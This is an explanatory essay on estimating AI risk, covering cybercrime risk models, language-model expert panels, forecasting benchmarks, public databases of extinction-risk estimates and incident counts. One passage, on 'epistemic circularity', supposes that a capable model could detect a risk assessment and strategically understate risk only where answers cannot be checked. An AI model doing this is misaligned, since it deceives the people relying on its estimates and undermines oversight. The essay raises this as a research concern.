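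Harder and more realistic tests would extend the scale. In SaferAI's results, the estimated loss changed much more with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores, probably because BountyBench's tasks are harder and closer to real attacks. Krys said the team was adding simulated computer networks, records of what AI systems do during tests, and incident trackers. Controlled trials, in which people attempt a task with and without AI, would measure uplift most directly, but they are expensive and can only cover existing systems.

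A new benchmark also needs new estimates, because the experts' answers refer to particular tasks on the old one. Going by SaferAI's costs and pace, replacing the human estimates for all nine scenarios one at a time would take about $90,000 and well over a year. In that time, the best AI systems might become too capable for the new benchmark as well.

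## Language models as members of an expert panel

Estimating the factors in one of SaferAI's nine cybercrime scenarios took human experts eight weeks and cost $10,000. Lorenz and Fritz later put the same questions to a panel of language models, which finished in 11 minutes and cost $11.

Researchers use language models as panel members mainly to save time and money. A conventional three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, and its experts may charge several hundred dollars an hour. SaferAI's nine scenarios needed thousands of estimates, so Murray and colleagues used language models for eight of the scenarios.

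### How Scalable Delphi works

Lorenz and Fritz call their method Scalable Delphi. It follows the human procedure closely, with a language model in every role.

The analyst writes the quantity to estimate and the relevant evidence, then instructs one model to answer as five specialists, or personas. For cybercrime, these are a network defender, an engineer who takes malicious software apart, an AI security researcher, an intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Each persona gives an estimate, a plausible range and a written reason. The model then acts as mediator and writes an anonymous summary of the answers, and the personas revise or confirm their estimates.

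The analyst takes the mean of the final answers, or the median if a few are much higher than the rest. In the ice-sheet study, Lorenz and Fritz averaged the personas' probability distributions, weighting them equally rather than by performance.

An analyst can also change one input and run the whole panel again, for example by removing a piece of evidence or rewording a question. A human panel can't do this as cleanly, because people remember their first answers.

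### Testing estimates that nobody can check

Nobody knows the true chance that a criminal gang with a certain AI system will break into a company, so Lorenz and Fritz can't score the panel's estimate of it. Instead, they set two conditions that any reliable estimator should meet. Its estimates must be accurate for similar, measured quantities, and they must improve when it receives relevant evidence. They rule out an estimator that fails either condition. They treat agreement with human experts only as supporting evidence, since the humans may be wrong.

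The researchers took AI systems' success rates on three hacking benchmarks, hid one result at a time, and had five personas estimate it from the other results and a description of each system. The hidden results serve as answers to seed questions in Cooke's sense. The table gives the correlation between estimates and true results (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship) and the average error in percentage points.

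| Benchmark | GPT-5.1: correlation, error | Claude Opus 4.1: correlation, error | Error from guessing the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.97, 5.7 | 0.95, 6.1 | 12.3 |
| Cybench | 0.97, 4.5 | 0.98, 4.9 | 20.0 |
| CyberGym | 0.91, 5.6 | 0.93, 4.9 | 16.7 |

The BountyBench correlations are less impressive than they look. That benchmark has three kinds of task (finding, exploiting and fixing software flaws) with very different success rates, so guessing the average rate for each kind gives a correlation of 0.79. Within one kind of task, the panels' correlation averaged 0.71.

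In the second condition, the researchers hid the names of the AI systems and the benchmarks. The correlations fell to 0.30 on BountyBench (within one kind of task), −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym. The negative values are partly caused by the test, because hiding a strong system's result lowers the average of the remaining results, and a panel that guesses near that average will guess too low. Most of the improvement came from restoring the systems' names, so the panels evidently relied on knowing which AI systems are better than others.

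That is a sensible use of evidence, but filling a gap among known results is easier than estimating a risk. On CyberGym, the largest error was for a hidden system that had outperformed every system shown to the panel, and risk models are mostly needed for systems like that.

The personas' ranges were also unreliable, containing the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz didn't ask for a fixed confidence level, so there is no exact target for this rate, but "plausible" ranges that contain the true value only 39% of the time are too narrow. They advise against reading the ranges as confidence intervals.

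Memorised benchmark results can't explain most of the panels' accuracy. The models are unlikely to have memorised results for BountyBench and CyberGym, which came out after the training data of both models ended. An early version of Cybench is older, so Lorenz and Fritz asked the models to recall its results with no other information. The average errors were 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus 4.1, roughly three to four times as large as the panels' errors. When they counted only results published after each model's training data ended, the panels' errors rose slightly, to 5.3 and 6.7 points.

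### An ambiguous question about ransoms

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated SaferAI's pilot study, in which two groups of human experts had disagreed about a gang's chance of making the malicious software it needed. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of the more worried group, Group A, by 5 percentage points on average. The two human groups differed by 16.6 points, so a panel that closely matched one group had to differ widely from the other. On the third puzzle, which some of the human experts had found tedious rather than difficult, the models' estimates were 51% to 61% and the humans' were 30% to 39%.

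In the larger ransomware study, both model panels gave much lower ransom estimates than the human experts. According to the question sheet, 30% of victims pay in a world without AI, and their average payment is $550,000. Participants then had to estimate the average ransom across all successful attacks. The human experts and one persona on each panel instead gave the average among victims who pay. The other four personas started from 30% of $550,000, or $165,000.

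The researchers found the cause in the models' reasoning traces, the text a model produces before its answer. It never appeared in Opus 4.1's written explanations. After the researchers reworded the question to ask about victims who pay, every persona started within 6% of $550,000. GPT-5.1's median then stayed within 6% of the human median at all five levels of AI ability, while Opus 4.1's rose to 1.7 times the human median at the highest level.

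The lower figure better fits the literal wording of the original question, so the gap wasn't simply a mistake by the models. An analyst who took the human answers as averages over all attacks would have overestimated ransoms more than threefold. Testing a question on a cheap panel of models could be a good way to find such ambiguities before paying human experts to answer it.

The second round of the original run made the problem worse. One Opus 4.1 persona had started at $575,000, based on the reading the researchers intended. After the mediator reported that one expert was notably higher than the rest, the persona cut its estimate to $275,000, explaining, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom." Human Delphi panels are also prone to this kind of conformity.

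### Close on probabilities, far apart on quantities

SaferAI compared its simulated experts, five personas of Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the nine people who had worked on the ransomware scenario. For probabilities, such as the chance that one step of an attack succeeds, the simulated estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. For quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, the simulated estimates were often lower, by up to 70%.

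Such gaps grow when a risk model multiplies its factors. If a panel's estimates of the three quantities among SaferAI's four main factors were all 70% too low, the annual loss would be too low by a factor of about 37 (1 / 0.3³). Murray and colleagues found that the human experts' estimate of how much AI increased the total loss was sometimes more than ten times the simulated estimate. They suspect their results for the other eight scenarios may be too low.

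The simulated experts also agreed with each other more than the human experts did. The humans' uncertainty grew steadily as the assumed AI became more capable, but the simulated experts' uncertainty did not. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower estimate for a more capable AI system, which makes little sense when that system can do everything the weaker one can. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) found a similar pattern in ordinary security work, where five models rated the risks in 18 questions lower than human professionals did, and with less variation.

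Lorenz and Fritz's results on the ransomware scenario show that language models don't always underestimate, so analysts can't correct their estimates by always raising them. The table shows median final estimates for the most capable AI system considered. The last row multiplies the two medians, which gives only a rough total.

| | Without AI | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
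| Attackers | 10 | 27 | 175 | 30 |
| Attempts each per year | 200 | 310 | 900 | 400 |
| Attempts in total | 2,000 | 8,370 | 157,500 | 12,000 |

Opus 4.1's estimates imply about 19 times as many attacks as GPT-5.1's. The written reasons don't explain the difference, since both panels mentioned the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, about equally often. The human experts might be wrong too, but an analyst who used only one of these models would not know how much the answer depended on the choice of model.

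### The ice-sheet study, rerun

To see whether the method works outside cybersecurity, Lorenz and Fritz repeated Bamber and colleagues' study of sea-level rise with five invented glaciologists. They compared the results with those of random groups of five drawn from 14 of the human experts, weighting everyone equally.

For the warmer scenario in 2050, both models' medians were about 65 mm, roughly half the human median of 120 mm. For 2300, GPT-5.1's median was still about half the human median, while Opus 4.1's was close to it. The two models' medians for 2300 differed by a factor of 2.6. The original study came out in 2019, so the models may have been trained on it, but they evidently didn't just repeat its results.

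The researchers then gave GPT-5.1 measurements made since 2018. Its medians fell by 11% to 28%, and the median for 2300 under high warming fell from 1,178 mm to 941 mm. This shows that researchers can update a finished study with new evidence within minutes, but not that the new estimates are better. The measurements covered six years at most and put each ice sheet's contribution only 0.1 or 0.2 mm above the earlier trend, which is less than the margin of error. A drop of 237 mm seems a large response to a few years of ice loss so close to that trend. Lorenz and Fritz don't say whether a drop that large is justified.

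### Five personas are not five experts

Averaging helps a human panel because its members make different mistakes. Five personas of one model share the same training and so probably many of the same mistakes. A standard formula shows how much this matters:

Effective number of experts = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of panellists and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If the errors are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), five panellists count as five independent panellists. If ρ is 0.8, an invented figure, five count as about 1.2, and a hundred personas would count as only about 1.25.

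Nobody can measure ρ for risks without known answers, but Lorenz and Fritz measured how much the personas disagreed. In the first round of the ransomware study, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points, and the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas had shrunk to 0.5 points, while the gap between models was still 4.4. When they replaced the five specialists in the pilot study with five identical "superforecasters", the panel's estimates moved by only two or three points.

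The close agreement at the end of such a study is therefore mostly between answers from the same model. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of answers in the first round and the disagreement between models. Using models from several companies is clearly better than adding personas, though these models are also trained on much of the same text and may share errors.

### The dispute over ForecastBench

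Forecasting real events is a good test of a model's judgment because nobody can memorise an outcome that hasn't happened yet, as the research group Epoch AI points out. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test, takes half its questions from data series such as share prices and half from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the institute reported that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. That month, a system from the company Cassi AI also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions for the first time. The institute considered the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

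Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the superforecasters had worked largely alone in 2024, with little updating. Teams forecast better than individuals in the intelligence tournaments, which suggests that working alone was a handicap. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* had made the opposite complaint, that the comparison set a single model against the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than the crowd's individual members. Both complaints are fair. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but it would address only part of the first complaint.

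A more serious problem is that entrants see the market's own price for each market question. Good Judgment pointed out that one model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) then compared 527 entries with the prices the entrants had seen. It found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none was demonstrably better after correction for the number of comparisons. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, came closest to beating the market price.

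Dominus also looked at models the institute had run both with and without the market prices. On a scale where answering 50% to every question scores 50, the models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. These models lacked the search tools that the best entrants use, so the result understates what AI can do. But a panel estimating how many extortion gangs a future AI system will create has no market price to start from.

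Other evidence supports near-parity between AI systems and human forecasters on short-run questions. In summer 2026, ten professional forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The 2026 gap is far too small to be statistically significant. A bigger panel isn't necessarily better, since a team of all 274 AI systems trailed the professionals by 12 points.

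Risk models need a different kind of forecast, which estimates what would happen if AI had a certain ability. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. Researchers there thought the systems had since improved but still trailed the best superforecasters. They are now testing whether AI can predict the effect of a single change, a task that resembles estimating uplift, by using *Freeciv*, a strategy game they can replay from a saved position with one thing altered.

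Alexander adds that the best human and AI forecasters have both kept underestimating AI progress. In summer 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, and AI solved one within months. Matching superforecasters is therefore weaker evidence that a model can forecast AI progress well.

### Using AI to estimate the risks of AI

When the panellists are language models, they share their origins with the systems whose risks they are estimating. Jackson and colleagues call this "epistemic circularity". They worry that more capable models may detect when they are taking part in a risk assessment and then give biased or even strategic estimates.

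None of the studies here found a model deliberately understating AI risk, but their tests would probably miss it. A model could understate the risk only on questions where nobody could check its answer, and answer accurately on the rest. High correlations on hacking benchmarks are therefore no evidence against this behavior.

As a precaution, analysts can avoid using the model under assessment, or a closely related one, as a panellist. Lorenz and Fritz's results suggest that this would reduce accuracy only slightly. GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, two models whose weights anyone can download, did about as well on the benchmark questions as GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.1. An analyst could keep a fixed copy of such a model and use it to assess systems built years later, although its knowledge would gradually become outdated.

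Jackson and colleagues also expect policymakers to trust human judgment more, and recommend panels that include both people and language models. The results from the ransomware scenario suggest that the models could estimate the many success probabilities, because they come close to human experts there. The experts could then spend their limited time on the numbers of attackers and attempts, where the models disagree most.

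## Public collections of AI risks and risk estimates

Estimates of AI risk are scattered across papers, forum posts and interviews. Several public collections gather some of this material. The oldest that holds probabilities is a spreadsheet from 2020.

### Aird's database of existential risk estimates

In April 2020, Michael Aird of the research group Convergence Analysis published a spreadsheet of every estimate he could find of the chance of human extinction or a similarly extreme outcome. In *Database of existential risk estimates* (MichaelA, 2020), he explained that he did this because people kept citing one informal survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, whose median respondent gave a 19% chance of extinction by 2100. A later review put the number of respondents at 13. Aird believed that the survey had influenced his career choice, and he expected people to rely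 just as heavily on the philosopher Toby Ord's recently published estimates.

Aird hoped that a wide range of estimates would pull readers in different directions and so weaken the anchoring effect of any one estimate. He also linked to a blank template before the database so that people could write down their own estimates first.

For each estimate, Aird (2020) recorded who made it, when, what it was about, the figure as a percentage and the source. Other columns showed whether he had properly read the source and whether the earlier review had included it, and the last column held notes. Separate sheets held unconditional estimates, conditional estimates and estimates of less extreme events. In May 2020, the point estimates for AI on the unconditional sheet ranged from 0.05% to 50%. The table shows five of the AI entries.

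| Estimator | What the estimate is about | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Conference survey, 2008 | Extinction by 2100 from superintelligent AI | 5% |
| Toby Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe by 2120 from AI with the wrong goals | About 10% |
| Paul Christiano, 2019 | Loss in the future's expected value from the risk of AI with the wrong goals | About 10% |
| Stuart Armstrong, 2014 | Humanity not surviving AI | 33%, 40% or 50% |
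| Buck Shlegeris, 2020 | Existential catastrophe caused by AI, with no date | 50% |

Ord and Christiano both gave a figure of 10%, but for different things. A 10% loss of expected value could mean a 10% chance of losing everything or a 20% chance of losing half. Christiano also said that his numbers were "very made up" and that he would give different ones if asked again. Armstrong gave all three of his figures in one interview. These details are in the notes column, so anyone who copies only the percentages will lose them.

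One copy of the database has extra columns, apparently added by the person who copied it, that convert eight of the estimates of total risk to a common period of 100 years and average them. The mean is 18.2% and the median 17.6%. The eight estimates still cover different events, including extinction, existential catastrophe, the end of present civilisation and "global catastrophic risk", so the average doesn't estimate the probability of any one event.

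### How the database grew and when it stopped

Readers suggested additions by commenting on the spreadsheet or the post, and Aird copied the relevant ones in. In July 2020, one reader sent a remark by the physicist Frank Tipler, "I now think we humans will be wiped out this century". Aird added the quotation but left the estimate blank. Tipler might have meant a probability above 50%, or only that people should take the danger more seriously. He might also have been thinking of the end of civilisation rather than extinction. Leaving the estimate blank was right, because any number would have been Aird's guess at what Tipler meant.

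Another commenter argued that unconditional estimates are not directly useful for decisions because they already account for whatever people will do about the risk. Someone told there is a 5% chance of catastrophe might conclude that nothing can change it. Aird replied that the estimates still help people choose between risks, since he would act differently if he thought AI was 100 times as dangerous as engineered pandemics. Conditional and unconditional estimates are both useful, and it is better to keep them on separate sheets.

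The database was useful to people outside Aird's circle. One reader found new sources in it while preparing a report for a think tank at the Estonian parliament. Froolow (2022), in *Questions on databases of AI Risk estimates*, was looking for estimates of the steps between the invention of advanced AI and a catastrophe, such as how long people could contain a dangerous system. Most published estimates instead covered when advanced AI would arrive or how likely a catastrophe was overall. Froolow found many estimates in the database that would have been hard to locate otherwise, but noticed that it lacked some from the forecasting site Metaculus.

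In 2021 Aird wrote that his database could encourage "hedge drift", in which a claim loses its caveats as people repeat it, because the layout draws attention to the numbers and away from their context. Later that year he said he had thought of various improvements while building a similar database of nuclear risk estimates. He offered to review an improved copy and redirect his own links to it, and said he would probably pay for it if the work was very good.

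The offer to review and link to a new version is still on the front sheet, but Aird gives the date of the last update there as 1 May 2023, so the database predates the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the MIT Delphi study and SaferAI's cybercrime models. According to the front sheet, the estimates are also unlikely to be independent, because many of the estimators had seen each other's figures or talked at length. Ten entries near 10% therefore shouldn't be treated as ten separate pieces of evidence.

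### One survey, four questions

A single spreadsheet row can leave out much of what a survey found, as the best-known survey of AI researchers shows. In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the answers to four questions about human extinction or an equally bad outcome.

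Three of the questions asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One asked about future AI advances in general, one about people's inability to control advanced AI, and one about AI advances within the next 100 years. Each respondent got one of the three at random. Nearly everyone also answered a fourth question, which asked them to assume that machines will eventually do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

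| Question | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming AI that surpasses people | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

The second median is higher than the first, even though losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI advances could cause extinction. No respondent contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two questions. The two groups' answers also differed less than their medians did. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half of them say 10% or more. 47% of the first group and 51% of the second did so, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten.

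The choice between mean and median affects the estimate more than the wording of the question does here. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 16.2% to the first question, over three times the median. The fourth question had a mean of only 9%, though one would expect a higher figure because the question assumes very powerful AI and counts other terrible outcomes besides extinction. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which may have reminded them of the good ones.

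Wording had a much larger effect on dates. In the combined forecast, the chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people reached 50% by 2047, but the chance that they could do every occupation did not reach 50% until 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates ought to be close. A database that stored either date as "when AI researchers expect human-level AI" would mislead its users.

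About 15% of the researchers contacted took part, and the invitation did not mention risk. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that people who had given little or no thought to the social effects of such machines had the same 5% median, which is good evidence that the result didn't come from committed worriers being more likely to respond. That doesn't make the respondents skilled forecasters, and Grace and colleagues say that AI researchers are not experts in forecasting.

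The survey's individual answers are public, as *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes, which gives it a great advantage over most entries in Aird's database. Anyone who prefers a summary other than the median can calculate it. Tom Adamczewski has done this on a larger scale, and *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* describes his report and its open code.

Newspapers reduced all of this to one number. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in January 2024 reported that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The headlines omitted the survey's phrase "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which is the hedge drift Aird had described.

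AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. In its FAQ of October 2025 it still promised the results "soon", and they do not seem to have appeared since. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the first of the four questions to 241 language models and could compare their answers only with those from 2023. The models come from only 33 developers, so they are far fewer than 241 independent respondents. The same month, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a different survey of AI researchers, in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is a policy preference and cannot be converted into a probability.

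### Turning quotations into estimates

Most public figures have never filled in a survey about AI risk, so some collections use what they have said in interviews. The website *What's the risk of AI causing human extinction?* gives each person or organisation a verbal rating, from "very unlikely" to "almost certain", next to a dated quotation. It also labels the basis for each rating. Of the 22 ratings for extinction, four were clearly stated by the speaker, four are based on related statements and 14 are the editors' own estimates.

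The labels are a good idea, but the ratings under them are unreliable. The editors rated Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, "very unlikely" because he signed the statement "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The statement gives no probability, and someone could sign it whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%. For the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the editors inferred "unlikely" from a passage with no number in it. That year, Bengio had given a 20% probability that AI "turns out catastrophic", which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes.

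The site rated even clear numbers inconsistently. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said "maybe, like, 15%", which the site lists as "unlikely". Christiano's 10–20% has the same midpoint but appears as "little chance". For Metaculus, the editors used a 47% forecast of a "positive transition" to a world with superhuman AI and rated extinction "probably not", although a transition can fail to be positive without killing everyone. The entry for the AI Impacts survey combines the wording of the fourth question with the number of respondents who answered the first (1,321).

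If only explicit numbers were recorded, editors would not have to guess at estimates, but the numbers would still be answers to different questions. The table lists four statements that give explicit numbers. The first two come from Klainerman (2026), *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, and the website quotes the other two.

| Speaker | Estimate | Event | Deadline | Condition |
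|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | Human extinction | Not stated | Not stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% (as reported) | Human extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | 10–20% | AI takeover with many or most people dead | Not stated | Not stated |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, 2023 | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong for civilisation | Not stated | Not stated |

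Williams and Irving could agree completely even though Williams's estimate is higher. If Williams thought that regulation or a slowdown was fairly likely, and that the outcome would be safe if either happened, his unconditional estimate might be well below 50%.

Old numbers also circulate without their dates. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, September 2026) repeated Amodei's 10–25% almost three years after he gave it. Since giving his own estimate in 2023, Christiano has said he sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). He sounds more worried than he did in 2023, but "meaningful risk" has no definite numerical value. A careful editor would keep the old figure with its date and add the new statement beside it.

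That same month, CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reported only a lower limit. Recording it as 10% would use the bottom of the range, which "more than 10%" strictly excludes.

It is also unclear whether such numbers should be recorded at all. Geoffrey Hinton, whom Axios lists at 10–20%, told CNN that anybody who gives a probability like that is "just making a wild guess". Most of these figures come from a moment's thought in an interview, without a range, written reasons or a score. They are evidence of what influential people say they believe, which matters in politics, but they should count for less than a panel's considered answers.

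Whoever compiles a list decides which opinions readers see. A commenter on the forum post *P(doom) ranges from 10% to 99%* suggested that its range excluded many people. In Simon Fraser University's chart *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, definitions and time spans vary, according to its caption. The chart also marks people who lead or co-founded companies building advanced AI. These marks are useful, but they don't show which way a person's interest in a company might bias their estimate. An executive might play down a danger to avoid regulation or play it up to make the product seem powerful.

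### A catalogue of risks

The MIT AI Risk Repository instead lists what could go wrong. It contains 1,725 risks that researchers extracted from 74 existing frameworks, sorted into seven domains and 24 subdomains. A second classification records whether a person or an AI system causes the risk, whether the cause is intentional, and whether the risk arises before or after the system's release.

Each subdomain has a written definition, which MIT reproduces alongside its experts' ratings. "Fraud, scams, and targeted manipulation", for instance, covers using AI to gain a personal advantage by cheating, blackmail or impersonation. Shared definitions make it much easier to find every estimate about fraud, and to see which subjects have none.

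The repository has no probabilities, and no one can derive them by counting entries, because a risk that appears in 40 frameworks has been written about often but may still be unlikely. The Delphi panel of 272 experts had to supply its own ratings of the 24 subdomains.

A subdomain is also too broad to estimate as a whole. The fraud subdomain covers both a faked voice message that costs a pensioner $500 and the theft of $1 billion from a bank. Two estimates filed there may have nothing else in common, so each still needs its own event, threshold and deadline.

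### What incident counts can tell an estimator

Incident databases record harm that has already happened. Members of the public submit reports to the AI Incident Database, mostly from the news, and editors group those about the same event into one incident. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development runs a monitor that finds incidents by searching news articles automatically. Another collection, AIAAIC, includes controversies as well as incidents. These databases use different methods and definitions, so their totals differ, and anyone who bases an estimate on a count has to say which database it came from.

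These records list events but not their probabilities. To get a rate, an analyst needs to know how many incidents went unreported and how much people used AI over the same period. Suppose AI causes 1,000 harmful incidents this year and 1,000 next year, and journalists report 5% of them this year and 10% next year. The recorded count doubles from 50 to 100 although the amount of harm is the same. The count can also fall when harm has not, since newspapers may stop covering AI scams once they become routine.

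Even in a closely regulated industry like nuclear power, a shared database can miss most events. French operators report about 12,000 events a year, of which 600 to 800 count as significant for safety, according to *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*. Hardly any of them appear in the international database of nuclear events. Differences between countries in that database would therefore mostly reflect how they report events.

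Two incomplete databases can help to estimate what both have missed. If one lists 200 incidents, another lists 150, and 50 are in both, the second has found a quarter of the first's incidents. If it also found a quarter of all incidents, the total would be 600:

Estimated total = 200 × 150 / 50 = 600

This estimate assumes that each database finds incidents independently of the other. AI incident databases draw on much of the same news, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. That total is still a better guess than 300, the number of separate incidents in the two lists.

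Incident counts are most useful for frequent, visible harms. They can supply examples for a risk model, a minimum for the number of attacks, or answers to seed questions. They are much less informative about catastrophes. Even if the chance of a catastrophe were 45% every year, there would be a one-in-twenty chance of five years without one, so a few years without a catastrophe rule out only very high risks. The record so far also comes from years when AI systems were weaker than those the estimates are about.

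Nor does a count measure uplift, because these databases leave out comparable frauds without AI, which an analyst would need as a baseline.

### Is anyone maintaining a collection of estimates?

As of late 2026, Aird's database seems to have no maintained successor that brings together surveys, expert panels and individual statements about AI risk. Several active projects collect some of this material.

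The Forecasting Research Institute adds new estimates every month through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and tracks how its questions resolve, but it collects the estimates from its own panel. Metaculus continuously gathers forecasts on its own questions. MIT's site presents the results of a single Delphi study. The forum post on "P(doom)" advertises a tool called AI Safety Search, which finds dated statements by AI researchers in the original sources. The tool could help an editor find new estimates, but somebody would still have to work out what each speaker meant.

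In 2022, a commenter replying to Froolow pointed out that Metaforecast, a search engine for forecasts, included Aird's database, so users could search his entries alongside forecasts from other sites. A search engine makes old estimates easier to find but doesn't update them, and Aird last updated his database five months before AI Impacts ran its 2023 survey.

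## Why the panels' numbers differ and when they can be compared

Published estimates of AI risk differ so much that a reader could support almost any view by choosing among them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) attributes to Dario Amodei a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, while the experts on the institute's own monthly panel gave an AI-related catastrophe a 2% chance by 2050. It is unclear whether Amodei's figure covers only extinction. If it does, the disagreement seems even larger than the difference between the numbers, because the panel's question was about the death of more than a tenth of humanity, which is much more likely than extinction. But in 2023 Amodei gave a figure of 10–25% for something going "catastrophically wrong" for civilisation. If the newer 25% has the same meaning, it includes outcomes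 that the panel's question leaves out, and nobody can tell how much the two disagree.

The table compares three panels on the points that could change their results. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's column covers its question about a moderately harmful event, and the MIT column covers dangerous capabilities, the risk with the highest estimate.

| | 2022 tournament | Monthly panel, Wave 9 | MIT Delphi study |
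|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 80 experts, 89 superforecasters | AI experts, superforecasters, public | AI risk specialists |
| Training or record | Superforecasters' record | Superforecasters' record | Neither required |
| Incentive | Prizes for predicting others' forecasts | Fee, plus prizes for accuracy | None for accuracy |
| Threshold | Fewer than 5,000 people left | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 1 million deaths, $100 billion or intangible harm on that scale |
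| Time span | To 2100 | To 2050 | Five years, to 2030 |
| Condition | None | None | No new safeguards |
| Format | One probability | One probability | 100 points over five levels |
| Pooling | Median | Median | Mean |
| Experts' result | 3% | 62% | 21.5% |
| Superforecasters' result | 0.38% | 70% | Not asked |

Training and incentives probably account for little of the gap between 3% and 62%, because their measured effects are too small. In the intelligence tournaments, training improved Brier scores by about a tenth, and in the 2021 experiment on reciprocal scoring, prizes reduced people's errors by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

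The threshold matters far more. The monthly panel's estimates of 62% in the table and 2% for the death of more than a tenth of humanity come from the same survey and have the same deadline. The threshold also changes which group looks more worried. The superforecasters' estimate for extinction was about an eighth of the experts', but their estimate for the smaller event was slightly higher than the experts'.

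### A stricter threshold with a higher number

The monthly panel and the MIT study seem to contradict each other. The monthly panel's median estimates were 62% for the smaller event happening by 2050 and 25% for it happening by 2031 if it happens at all, which together imply a chance of about 16% by 2031. The MIT specialists gave a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone, with a threshold of a million deaths instead of 50. The MIT figure should be lower, because a million deaths should be less likely than 50, and one kind of risk should be less likely to cause harm than all kinds together.

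The 16% is only a rough guide, and three invented experts show how wrong a product of two medians can be.

| | Event by 2050 | If so, by 2031 | Event by 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 95% | 50% | 47.5% |
| Expert B | 62% | 10% | 6.2% |
| Expert C | 20% | 25% | 5% |
| Median | 62% | 25% | 6.2% |

The medians in the first two columns are the real panel's. Their product is about 16%, but the median expert in the table gives 6%. If the same answers had been paired differently (95% with 25%, 62% with 50% and 20% with 10%), the median would have been 24%. The MIT figure falls between 6% and 24%, so there may be no contradiction.

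The MIT figure is also a mean, which a few very high answers can pull up. The study's interval implies a standard deviation of about 27 points. If individual answers followed a beta distribution with that standard deviation and a mean of 21.5%, the median would be about 9%. This is a rough estimate because real answers cluster at round numbers, but the choice of mean or median could by itself change which panel's figure is higher.

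The condition also raises the MIT figure, because it rules out new safeguards, whereas the monthly panel's members could allow for any they expected. The MIT estimate with practical safeguards was 12%, and a forecast that made neither assumption would presumably fall between the two MIT figures.

The monthly panel asked about a single event, but some of the MIT specialists added up losses over five years. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the MIT study had defined a catastrophic outcome as "an event", a word that the study's severity scale doesn't use. The difference between a single event and accumulated losses is important for cybercrime. If AI caused 4% of the $500 billion a year in GovAI's estimate, the losses would reach $100 billion in five years without any single disaster.

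Most of the specialists can't have been adding up losses, or their mean for cyberattacks and weapons would have been much higher than 21%. But a minority doing so could have raised the mean. If 15% of the specialists added up losses and answered 90%, while the rest imagined a disaster and answered 9%, the mean would be 21%.

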